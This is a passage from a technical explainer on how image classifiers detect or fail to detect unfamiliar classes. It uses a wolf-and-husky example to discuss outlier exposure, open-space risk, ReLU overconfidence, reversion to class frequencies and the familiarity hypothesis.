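| CIFAR-10 | six unrelated collections | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Some Tiny ImageNet classes | other Tiny ImageNet classes | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Some bird species | less similar bird species | 0.88 | 0.79 (places), 0.75 (general) |
| Some bird species | more similar bird species | 0.79 | 0.74 (places), 0.70 (general) |

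The first two rows use confidence as the rejection score, and the others use the largest logit. Outlier exposure nearly solved the easiest test but made unseen birds clearly harder to recognize as unseen. It did help on at least one large collection, raising the AUROC for the less similar unseen classes from 0.80 to 0.82 when the known classes were the full ImageNet and the outliers were photographs of places.

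Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the outside pictures used in training and the unseen pictures in the test. In the small tests, the training picture most similar to a test picture was usually an outside picture. In the large tests it often wasn't, and performance fell as the distance grew. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that the two sets need not be close, because a network trained on house numbers became better at detecting emojis after exposure to natural photographs. But that network had an average AUROC of 0.98 before the exposure, so it had little room to improve.

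Overlap can also make a method look better than it is. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of standard tests, requires that no outside class appear in both training and testing. The previous version broke that rule, so a network could do well by recognizing classes it had effectively been taught.

General web photographs would probably be enough for the three-bear classifier to handle desks and pizzas. The bird results give little reason to expect the same for a sun bear or a wolverine, unless the outside pictures include similar animals.

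### Open-space risk

All the methods that use outside pictures depend on which pictures someone collects. Another approach tries to limit how much of the feature space the known classes claim. Researchers call the regions with no training pictures open space. Bendale and Boult, adapting an earlier definition by Scheirer and colleagues, draw a ball of radius $r$ around every training example of a class and count everything outside the balls as open space. The open-space risk of the class is the share of its territory that lies in open space:

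$$R_O = \frac{\text{volume of open space labelled as the class}}{\text{total volume labelled as the class}}$$

Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 10, and the balls around the grizzly pictures cover the stretch from 5.5 to 7.5. A classifier that labels everything above 5 "grizzly" covers 5 units, of which 3 are open space, so its open-space risk is 3/5, or 0.6. If the feature runs to 100 instead, the same classifier covers 95 units, of which 93 are open space, and the risk rises to 0.98. A classifier that accepts only the stretch from 5.5 to 7.5 has no open-space risk, but it rejects a slightly unusual grizzly at 7.7. Training therefore has to balance open-space risk against ordinary errors. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes this balance as the goal of open-set recognition.

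In their review of pattern recognition, Zhang and colleagues name two difficulties in applying this definition: deciding what counts as open space and finding a form of the risk that a computer can calculate. An early method, the 1-vs-set machine, replaced the single border of a linear classifier with two parallel ones and assigned the slab between them to a class. This works well in the example with one feature, but with hundreds of features the slab still extends without limit in every direction parallel to its borders.

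One proposal from the AI safety community, published as a blog post, lets the classifier answer "unknown" and adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the share of the input space assigned to the known classes. The regions assigned to the bears would then be only as large as needed to classify most of them correctly, and would expand when new training pictures required it. Training would not need pictures of anything other than the bears.

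The volume is hard to measure. One can calculate it exactly for a small decision tree, which splits its inputs by a series of simple rules. But there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static, so random samples would reveal almost nothing about the regions where bears are. The post therefore suggests compressing the pictures into a shorter list of numbers with a second network, an autoencoder, and probing that smaller space from the outside inwards until the classifier stops outputting "unknown". This method relies on almost all the volume of a ball with many dimensions being close to its surface. The outermost 1 per cent of the radius holds 3 per cent of the volume in three dimensions and more than 99 per cent in 512.

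Even so, the number of probes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten positions along each of 20 dimensions make $10^{20}$ combinations. The autoencoder may also compress a desk into the same region as a bear, in which case no penalty on volume can separate them. The volume of a region is also a poor guide to how often people will photograph the things in it. Foxes and wolverines may occupy a tiny region near the bears, so a classifier could stop labeling nearly all the empty space as bears and still mislabel those animals. The post proposes an experiment on very small inputs but reports no results.

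*OpenOOD v1.5* avoids the last problem by replacing volume with probability. It defines the risk as the share of outside pictures among those the system accepts, when known and outside pictures are equally common. But calculating this requires knowing which outside pictures will turn up, and the volume penalty was attractive because it avoided that requirement.

Some methods limit the region assigned to each class indirectly. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) says that restricting open space directly is almost impossible because it contains so many potential unknowns. Its method instead learns reciprocal points, which represent everything outside a class, and keeps the class's training examples within a limited distance of them. Wang and colleagues tested a later version, using the largest logit as the rejection score. Compared with ordinary training,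 it raised the AUROC for unseen Tiny ImageNet classes from 0.81 to 0.85, but lowered it for unseen bird species, from 0.88 to 0.84 for the less similar species and from 0.79 to 0.75 for the more similar ones.

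## How confident a network is far from its training data

Two well-known results seem to conflict on how confident a network is when an input is far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks, confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves farther away. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found experimentally that predictions usually drift towards a constant, which for most classifiers has fairly low confidence. The two results use different ideas of distance, and a photograph of an animal the network was never trained on, such as a bear, is not clearly far away in either sense.

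### Networks made of straight pieces

ResNets and many other image networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between their layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The other steps mostly multiply by fixed weights and add, so the whole network is piecewise linear. The space of possible inputs is divided into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. With a single input number, for example, $\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1)$ is flat below 0, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope 2 above 1, however large $x$ becomes.

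Now take a picture $x$ and multiply every pixel value by a factor $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input travels along a straight line away from the all-black picture. A straight line that leaves one of the regions can't enter it again, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them. At some point the line therefore enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $j$ is

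$$o_j(\alpha x) = \alpha s_j + a_j$$

where the slope $s_j$ and the constant $a_j$ no longer change. If class $k$ has the steepest slope, its softmax probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (s_k - s_j) + (a_j - a_k)}}$$

Each exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum shrinks to zero and $p_k$ approaches one. This is the theorem of Hein and colleagues that scaling up almost any input far enough brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

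An example with one input number shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the logits are $2x$ for wolf and $x$ for husky, so they differ by $x$.

| $x$ | Logit for wolf | Logit for husky | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Adding a constant to the husky logit only delays the rise in the probability of "wolf" as $x$ grows. If the wolf logit is $2x$ and the husky logit is $x + 5$, that probability is 2 per cent at $x = 1$ and 99.3 per cent at $x = 10$.

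The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical input weights in any region. If the logits were $2x + 1$ and $2x$, they would always differ by 1, and the confidence would stay at 73 per cent however large $x$ became. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical weights for two classes, unless its output was constant anyway.

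Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't remove the problem. A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all its logits by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example reaches 73 per cent at $x = 10$ instead of $x = 1$, and 99.995 per cent at $x = 100$. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold fails too, because the furthest inputs get the highest confidence.

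Radial basis function networks, by contrast, become less confident far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps and therefore the logits are close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and concluded that overconfidence far from the training data comes from the architecture and is not a necessary property of classifiers.

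### Scaling up noise

To test the theorem, the researchers trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), a set of house numbers, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in a hundred classes). They then looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply a picture of random noise to bring the network's confidence to 99.9 per cent, and always found one. The median factor over 10,000 noise pictures was 1.5 for the digits, 28.1 for the house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

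Most of these inputs are no longer pictures, because a pixel value has a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, no camera can produce a value of 8. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. If $x$ in the example above were the brightness of a single pixel on this scale, the confidence in "wolf" could never exceed 73 per cent.

A photograph of a bear therefore isn't far away in the theorem's sense. Its pixel values lie in the same range as those in a photograph of a wolf or a husky, and only their arrangement differs. A photograph of a black bear at dusk is closer to the all-black picture than one of a husky in the snow is.

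A network can still be very confident when pixel values stay within the permitted range. The researchers also moved every out-of-range value in the scaled noise to the nearest permitted one. At the typical factor for CIFAR-10, this leaves about seven in eight of the values at their maximum. The results were valid pictures, and between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of them still got a confidence above 95 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover these pictures, but a real network has thousands of inputs and large weights, so its logits can differ greatly even when every pixel value is permitted.

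### Training on noise

The remedy that Hein and colleagues tested resembles outlier exposure, but its outside pictures are artificial. Half of them were training pictures with their pixels shuffled and half were random values, and the researchers blurred both kinds so that they contained larger patches. Every batch of training pictures was half noise. The simpler version of the method adds the logarithm of the confidence on each noise picture $z$ to the usual loss, so that training lowers it. The stronger version first searches near each noise picture for the one with the highest confidence, and lowers that:

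$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{u \text{ near } z} \; \ln \Big( \max_j \, p_j(u) \Big)$$

Here "near" means that no pixel value differs by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average confidence of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which the lowest possible confidence is 0.1.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | With noise | With the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
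| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The method almost completely solved the problem of noise without adding errors on the known classes, and it helped a lot with house numbers. It did nothing for classrooms or for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result matters most for animals, since the dataset's classes include bears, wolves and foxes. A network can apparently learn that blurry static is unfamiliar without learning anything about unfamiliar animals. Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same with their own noisy pictures.

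The theorem applied even to the stronger version. The typical factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for the digits, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After the researchers moved the values back into range, the share of pictures above 95 per cent confidence was 3.4 per cent for CIFAR-10 and zero for CIFAR-100, but still 50.2 per cent for house numbers.

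### Drifting towards the class frequencies

Kang and colleagues started from a different question: what would a network answer if it had to ignore the picture? The best such answer is the one that minimizes the average training loss. If a share $f$ of the training pictures are wolves and the network always gives "wolf" the probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-f \ln p - (1 - f) \ln (1 - p)$$

and the lowest value is at $p = f$. With nine wolves to each husky, the loss is 0.69 if $p$ is 50 per cent, 0.33 at 90 per cent and 0.47 at 99 per cent. For a classifier, the best answer without looking is therefore the class frequencies in the training data. The hypothesis is that predictions move towards this answer as the inputs become less like the training data.

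The researchers tested it on eight datasets. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted photographs, and ImageNet networks on sketches, paintings and other renditions of the same objects. They tested other networks on household objects shown as clip art instead of product photographs, skin lesions from patients in another country, blurred faces, or product reviews by different customers. The test closest to new animals used BREEDS, where the categories stay the same but the kinds within them change, as if a network had learned "bear" from grizzlies and was then tested on polar bears.

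To measure how far a set of test pictures was from the training set, the researchers passed both sets through a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The score is the average probability this classifier gives that the test pictures come from the test set, so 0.5 means it can't tell the sets apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions came closer to the constant answer, and the trend was similar for different network designs and loss functions.

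Kang and colleagues point out that the score can be high even when the network handles the test set well. For example, a test set containing only one familiar type of training picture is easy to tell from the full training set. The evidence from the product reviews is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Misclassified examples probably tend to get less confident predictions regardless of the shift.

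Their explanation is that unusual pictures produce smaller features. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond strongly to a small number of patterns in the training pictures. Unusual pictures match these patterns less well, so their features shrink from layer to layer, until the constants that each layer adds determine most of the output. When the researchers replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the remaining constants produced an output close to the class frequencies. They saw the same shrinking in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

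There were exceptions. Pictures of digits altered specifically to fool the network produced larger features, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when speckled noise was added to pictures of faces given to a network that estimated people's ages. It predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, perhaps because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the faces moved the predictions toward the constant, as expected. A strange picture can thus produce large features if its strangeness resembles something the network uses.

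### Nine wolves to every husky

If the wolf and husky classifier had been trained on equal numbers of both animals, reversion would pull its answers for unusual pictures towards 50 per cent, the lowest confidence it can give. With nine wolves to each husky, reversion would pull them towards 90 per cent "wolf". That confidence would reflect the proportion of wolves in the training data, though it could be mistaken for recognition. A threshold of 80 per cent would reject an answer at 50 per cent and accept one at 90 per cent.

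The experiments only partly support this inference. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so predicting the class frequencies there is the same as giving every class equal probability. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that smaller outputs alone would explain how their classifiers behave. Their evidence against this explanation is that, in networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became stranger.

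In a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-class network, the final constant depends only on the training examples closest to the border between the classes. If those examples include as many huskies as wolves, the constant would be near zero, and the network's confidence would be pulled towards 50 per cent, even if the full training set had nine times as many wolves as huskies.

More direct evidence comes from networks trained on unbalanced data and tested on new classes. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had a hundred times as many pictures as the rarest. When the detectors they tested failed to reject pictures from outside the training classes, the networks tended to label those pictures as one of the common classes. Among pictures of known classes, the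 detectors were most likely to reject those of the rare classes. *MARVEL* (2026) describes the same two problems. But Liu, Fu and colleagues explain them by the fact that common classes occupy more of the feature space, which could produce this pattern without the networks reverting to a constant.

A standard correction divides each probability by the frequency of its class in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the training data has nine wolves for every husky, a bear scored as 90 per cent "wolf" and 10 per cent "husky" ends up with 50 per cent for each, while a real wolf scored as 99.9 per cent "wolf" keeps 99.1 per cent. The correction removes misleading confidence that comes from the class frequencies, but not confidence that comes from the bear's own features.

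Kang and colleagues also used reversion to make a network decline to answer. They trained it to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns −3.5 on average, so a network that reverts to the average rewards will abstain. The network abstained more often as the pictures became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never did.

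With equal numbers of wolves and huskies, the average reward for either label would be −1.5, and the network would still abstain by default. With nine wolves to each husky, however, always answering "wolf" would earn an average of 0.5, so the network would revert to "wolf". The penalty for a wrong label would have to be more than 9 to prevent this.

### Large features, small features and bears

The two results are compatible because the network's confidence depends on the size of the features entering the last layer. As the features grow without limit, the layer's constants stop mattering and one class's lead over the others keeps increasing. As the features shrink to zero, the output comes to depend only on the constants. If a single feature replaces the input in the earlier example, the probability of "wolf" is 99.995 per cent when the feature is 10 but only 52 per cent when it is 0.1.

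Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings. They argue in part that softmax outputs cannot diverge because they never exceed one. But this doesn't resolve the conflict, since the theorem is about the probability approaching one as the difference between the logits grows without limit.

Their experiments do offer some evidence beyond ReLU. GELU, a smooth function common in newer networks, is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly straight for large positive ones. Of 15 small GELU networks trained to predict $x^2$ from $x$, 14 produced outputs that kept growing in both directions outside the training range. These networks predicted numbers, not classes, but if two logits in a classifier grew at different rates in this way, its confidence would also approach 100 per cent.

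Layer normalization, which vision transformers use, rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, separately for each input, so making an input brighter doesn't keep making its features larger. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within bounds for every input. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, not classifiers, although small networks behaved the same way in the paper's experiments. Bounded outputs can still give high confidence; for example, logits of 10 and 0 give a confidence of 99.995 per cent.

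Other recent work also finds both kinds of behaviour. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, networks for tabular data give the same answer for every sufficiently distant input. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) argues that the correct class probabilities are undefined where training examples have zero probability, and shows experiments in which networks behave unpredictably there.

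Neither the theorem nor the reversion experiments show what a network will do with a bear. The theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit. Kang and colleagues tested altered versions of known classes, so every picture still had a correct label, whereas a bear would have none among the network's classes. The size of the bear's features depends on how much it shares with wolves and huskies, which the familiarity hypothesis addresses. Fur, a snout and a forest might produce large features where a desk would produce small ones.

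*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) comes closer to the case of new classes, with a theoretical result about networks that continue training long after they have fitted their training pictures, with a mild penalty on large weights. Under its assumptions, the features of an out-of-distribution class shrink to zero, and the average prediction for that class gives all labels equal probability. The result applies only to classes that meet the paper's definition of out-of-distribution, which a bear with wolf-like features might not. Individual predictions can also be confident even when the average is evenly split. If a classifier with only the labels "wolf" and "husky" gave half the bears 99 per cent "wolf" and the other half 99 per cent "husky", the average for each label would be 50 per cent.

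In measurements by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on known classes and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. Full reversion to an even guess among its ten classes would have meant 0.1, so confidence fell only about a fifth of the way. Average confidence was higher on noise, at 0.825, although noise surely looks less like the training photographs. In the network trained on digits, confidence was lower on noise than on handwritten letters, 0.463 against 0.821, as reversion would suggest. New classes do tend to lower confidence, but it is hard to predict how much from how strange the pictures look.

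### An extra class that wins far away

An ordinary "other" class doesn't escape the theorem, because its logit is also a straight line far from the data and any known class may have a steeper one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for the extra logit. With features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, it is

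$$o_{\text{other}} = w_1 x_1^2 + w_2 x_2^2 + \dots + w_d x_d^2 + b$$

and all the weights have to be positive. The known classes use the plain features, so if the features grow without limit, the squares eventually overtake them. The paper proves that in such a network no known class can approach 100 per cent confidence on far-away inputs, and that in a ReLU network the extra class almost always wins there.

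An invented example with one feature $g$ illustrates the effect of the squared terms. The logits are $2g$ for wolf, $g$ for husky and $0.1g^2 - 2$ for the extra class.

| Feature $g$ | Wolf | Husky | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 45% | 6% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The extra class gets the highest probability only when $g$ is above about 21. At 10, the classifier still gives wolf a probability close to 1. At 0.1, where the features have shrunk as Kang and colleagues describe, the square is too close to zero to have an effect. For those inputs the network has to be trained on outside pictures, and Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on the same 300,000 pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues provide for outlier exposure.

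They then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on noise scaled up 10,000 times and on six collections of inputs at ordinary scale, two of which were also noise. The table shows how many outside inputs passed as known when the threshold accepted 95 per cent of the known pictures.

| Training | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Six outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 51% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% |
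| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% |

The squares worked as intended on the scaled noise. The ordinary extra class was less reliable. It averaged 20 per cent over five training runs, with an equally large error margin, which suggests that it failed completely in one run and worked in the others. The two kinds of extra class did equally well on the six collections, so the improvement over ordinary training there must come mainly from the outside pictures.

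Outlier exposure, which trains for equal probabilities, did worse than either extra class. In the tests by Bisgin and colleagues, training for equal probabilities had usually beaten an "other" class. The rejection score may explain the difference, since Rashid and colleagues used the probability of the extra class, while Bisgin and colleagues used the highest probability of any known class. An extra class may also suit unbalanced data better. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls equal probabilities an ineffective target when some classes are much more common than others, and trains a separate class for outside pictures instead.

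## Coyote, fox or bear: how kinship with the known classes changes the error

Squared features help with inputs far from anything in the training set, but a coyote looks a lot like a wolf. Tests on thousands of species suggest that close relatives of the known classes are the hardest animals to reject, and a network can mislabel them with very high confidence.

### Counting hops

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, used the biological family tree to measure the effect of kinship on the error. They used iNat2021, a collection of about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the nature website iNaturalist. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species, and held out other species for testing.

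For each unseen species, the researchers counted the steps, or hops, up the taxonomic tree to the first group it shares with any training species. A bird one hop away belongs to the same genus as a training species. To get birds two hops away, the researchers withheld whole genera but kept another genus of the same family in training.

| Hops | Smallest shared group | Unseen species, bird test | Unseen species, insect test | Example for a wolf and husky classifier |
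|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 | 505 | coyote |
| 2 | family | 180 | 333 | red fox |
| 3 | order | 170 | 99 | brown bear |
| 4 | class | 94 | 88 | moose |
| 5 | phylum | 930 | 226 | eagle |
| 6 | kingdom | 2,972 | 2,636 | beetle |
| 7 | none of these | 4,607 | 4,587 | oak tree |

The last column is only an illustration, since Lang and colleagues did not test a wolf and husky classifier. A network that separates 745 kinds of bird also learns far more detail than one that separates wolves from huskies.

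The networks were ResNet-50s trained from scratch. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet might already have learned to recognize some of the unseen animals, which would make the test too easy.

### The familiarity trap

When the largest logit was the rejection score, the average AUROC at one hop was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, and it generally rose with distance.

Bird networks trained on coarser labels (genus, family and order) averaged 0.760, 0.774 and 0.732 at two, three and four hops. Networks trained on species scored higher at every distance, so more detailed labels helped even with birds that were only distant relatives.

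The only exception to the trend was a drop between six hops and seven, where the unseen pictures show plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear behind the birds and insects in the training pictures, so pictures of plants resemble what the network was trained on. If so, an oak tree might be harder to reject than a beetle.

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to confidently mistake a new species for a similar known one. Its supplement shows eight unseen birds that each got a very high logit for a known species of the same genus. The confidence was at least 89 per cent for six of them and rounded to 100 per cent for two. These are the worst cases, and a non-expert would also struggle to tell the birds apart.

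On this evidence, the coyote should be the hardest of the three animals to recognize as unfamiliar, followed by the fox and then the bear. Calling a coyote a wolf is also a smaller zoological error than calling a bear a wolf, but confusing similar species can still be dangerous. Lang and colleagues give the example of a program that mistakes an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom for a similar edible one.

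### Other tests with close relatives

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already tested sibling classes on a smaller scale. They took five groups of similar ImageNet classes and omitted each class in turn, training a network on the rest of its group and checking whether low confidence identified images of the omitted class.

The measure was average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the share of unseen pictures in the test.

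| Group | Classes | Average precision | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 24% | 8% |
| Cars | 10 | 22% | 10% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 19% | 11% |
| Spiders | 6 | 21% | 17% |
| Fungi | 6 | 43% | 17% |

Every group scored above chance, but the spiders only slightly. In the same test on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent, the score was 49 per cent when the missing class was deer, 25 per cent for dogs and 14 per cent for automobiles. The automobile score was probably so low because trucks were among the known classes.

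Ahmed and Courville also showed how little the usual tests with unrelated pictures can prove. Their simple statistical model of pixel colours, which did not represent objects, separated CIFAR-10 from four of five outside collections with an average precision above 96 per cent. Its average precision was only 11 per cent when the unseen pictures came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training.

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduces an "easy" and a "hard" test for networks trained on ImageNet, each with a thousand unseen classes. The classes in the hard test are closer in meaning to the known ones. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) tests a ResNet-34 on both and reports an AUROC of 0.818 on the easy test and 0.732 on the hard one.

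Some of that gap may come from faulty test pictures. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites a check which found that over 40 per cent of the material in these tests overlaps with ImageNet's known classes. The tests count it as an error when a network correctly accepts such a picture.

The most recent large test supports the same pattern with moths. In *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the moths of three regions and tested 37 rejection methods on unseen moths from nearby areas, moths from Australia, and other insects and arachnids. The nearby moths were the hardest to reject, and more of them shared a genus with a known moth. Rejecting images by the network's confidence alone remained a strong baseline against more elaborate methods. Training on extra moth species also helped, and the number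 of species mattered most for the nearby moths.

### Better classifiers and the family tree

Classifiers that are more accurate on the known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones, so they may be better at rejecting a coyote. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC across small standard tests. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard test and 0.63 for the easy one.

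Higher accuracy on the known classes doesn't always come with better detection of missing ones. Ahmed and Courville hid random patches of the training pictures, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.0 to 96.3 per cent but did not improve average precision in detecting classes left out of training. They argue that a network can score well by relying on shallow cues, such as fur when only one of the known animals has it.

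Lang and colleagues tried using the family tree in training. In one version, they gave the network extra output layers to predict genus, family and order as well as species, which encourages the backbone to give related species similar features. In another version, they trained the backbone to make those extra layers fail, so that it would rely on details specific to each species.

| Training | AUROC at one hop, birds | AUROC at one hop, insects |
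|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| With the family tree | 0.693 | 0.766 |
| Against the family tree | 0.699 | 0.766 |

Training against the family tree and training with it raised AUROC by almost the same small amount, so AUROC alone is weak evidence that hiding the tree caused the gain. The evidence is stronger on a measure related to average precision, where training against the tree raised the result for birds from 0.648 to 0.691 and training with it raised the result only to 0.659. However, training against the tree worsened rejection of more distant species, for which training with the tree could help.

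Neither version would help the wolf and husky classifier, because wolves and huskies belong to the same genus. An extra layer for the genus would have only one possible output, so it would have nothing to learn.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer suggest why relatives are so hard to reject. Under their familiarity hypothesis, the largest logit is low mainly because the image lacks features the network has learned, not because it contains anything new.

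A picture of a cat could get a low logit for "dog" because it only weakly activates the features that count in favour of "dog", or because it activates features that count against "dog". The hypothesis predicts that the first reason matters much more.

To test this, the researchers used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and held back seven, including cats, cars and sofas. They then blurred each known object inside its outline and left the background sharp. If a feature changed, it must have depended at least partly on the object.

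This let the researchers sort the features by whether blurring weakened or strengthened them, and by whether they counted for or against a class. Because a logit is a weighted sum of the features, they could then work out which features had lowered the logit of an unseen object compared with an average known object. These results are for the unseen picture with the lowest score.

| Kind of feature | Drop in the logit |
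|---|---|
| Responds to the object, counts for the class | 6.23 |
| Responds when something is missing, counts against the class | 1.11 |
| Responds to the object, counts against the class | 0.13 |
| Responds when something is missing, counts for the class | 0.05 |

In this picture, 83 per cent of the drop comes from missing familiar features of the first kind. The picture was an extreme case, but the same kind of feature explained nearly all the variation in score among the 857 unseen pictures. In the pictures that were hardest to reject, the familiar features were even stronger than in an average picture of the known class.

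Blurring leaves an object's outline in place, so the method can miss features that respond only to the outline. The experiment also explains a score that often failed, since the network was poor at rejecting these objects, with an AUROC of 0.67.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a picture's features are from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. This method uses every feature, even those that don't matter for that class. The prediction held, with the largest logit reaching an AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-10 and 0.732 on the hard ImageNet test, against 0.597 and 0.515 for the Mahalanobis method. However, a distance measure could also fail for other reasons.

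The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look new. When the researchers compared blurred known objects with sharp unknown ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A wolf half hidden behind a tree may therefore be rejected as unknown because too few of its features are visible.

The third was that training on additional classes would produce better features and so better rejection. With ten known and ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.757. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised it to 0.886, although the rejection score still used only the ten known logits. But the training loss also pushes those ten logits down for every picture of the 80 extra classes, much as outlier exposure discourages confident answers on pictures from outside the known classes. The improvement may therefore come partly from this direct training in rejection, not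 only from better features.

### What the coyote has and the bear lacks

To illustrate the hypothesis, suppose that a wolf and husky classifier's logit for "wolf" gives a weight of 3 to a long muzzle, 2 to pointed ears and 2 to a grey coat. The backbone also has a feature for a shoulder hump, like a grizzly's, but its weight is zero.

| Picture | Muzzle | Pointed ears | Grey coat | Hump | Logit for wolf |
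|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Coyote | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Bear | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Bear, muzzle close to the camera | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 7.0 |

The coyote has nearly all the features the classifier uses to recognize a wolf, so it scores above almost any threshold low enough to accept wolves. The first bear gets a low score because it has no pointed ears and little grey fur. Its hump doesn't affect the score. In the second picture, the muzzle is prominent enough to offset the missing features, and the bear scores as high as the average wolf.

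The example assumes that the backbone has a feature for humps. Training only on wolves and huskies does not reward a network for learning one, or for learning features that wolves and huskies share but bears lack. The network might also identify wolves mainly by their lack of husky features, which bears lack too. A bear could then be harder to reject than its distance in the family tree suggests.

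Dietterich and Guyer also point out that if a wolf and a bear are in the same picture, the bear goes unnoticed because the wolf supplies all the familiar features. They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one alone.

### COSTARR and the features that training plays down

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that scores based on logits mostly detect missing familiar features, but argue that the network often has more information than these scores use. A network trained to separate many known classes gives most features a small weight in any one class. A feature that matters for bears may barely affect the logit for "wolf". Their attenuation hypothesis is that these small weights help to tell known classes apart, but also discard signs that a picture belongs to none of them.

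Their method, COSTARR, brings those signs back without retraining the network. It takes the raw features of a picture, adds a second list in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for the winning class, and compares the combined list $C$ with the average list $\mu$ for training pictures of that class. The score is

$$S = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C \cdot \mu}{\lVert C \rVert \, \lVert \mu \rVert}\right)$$

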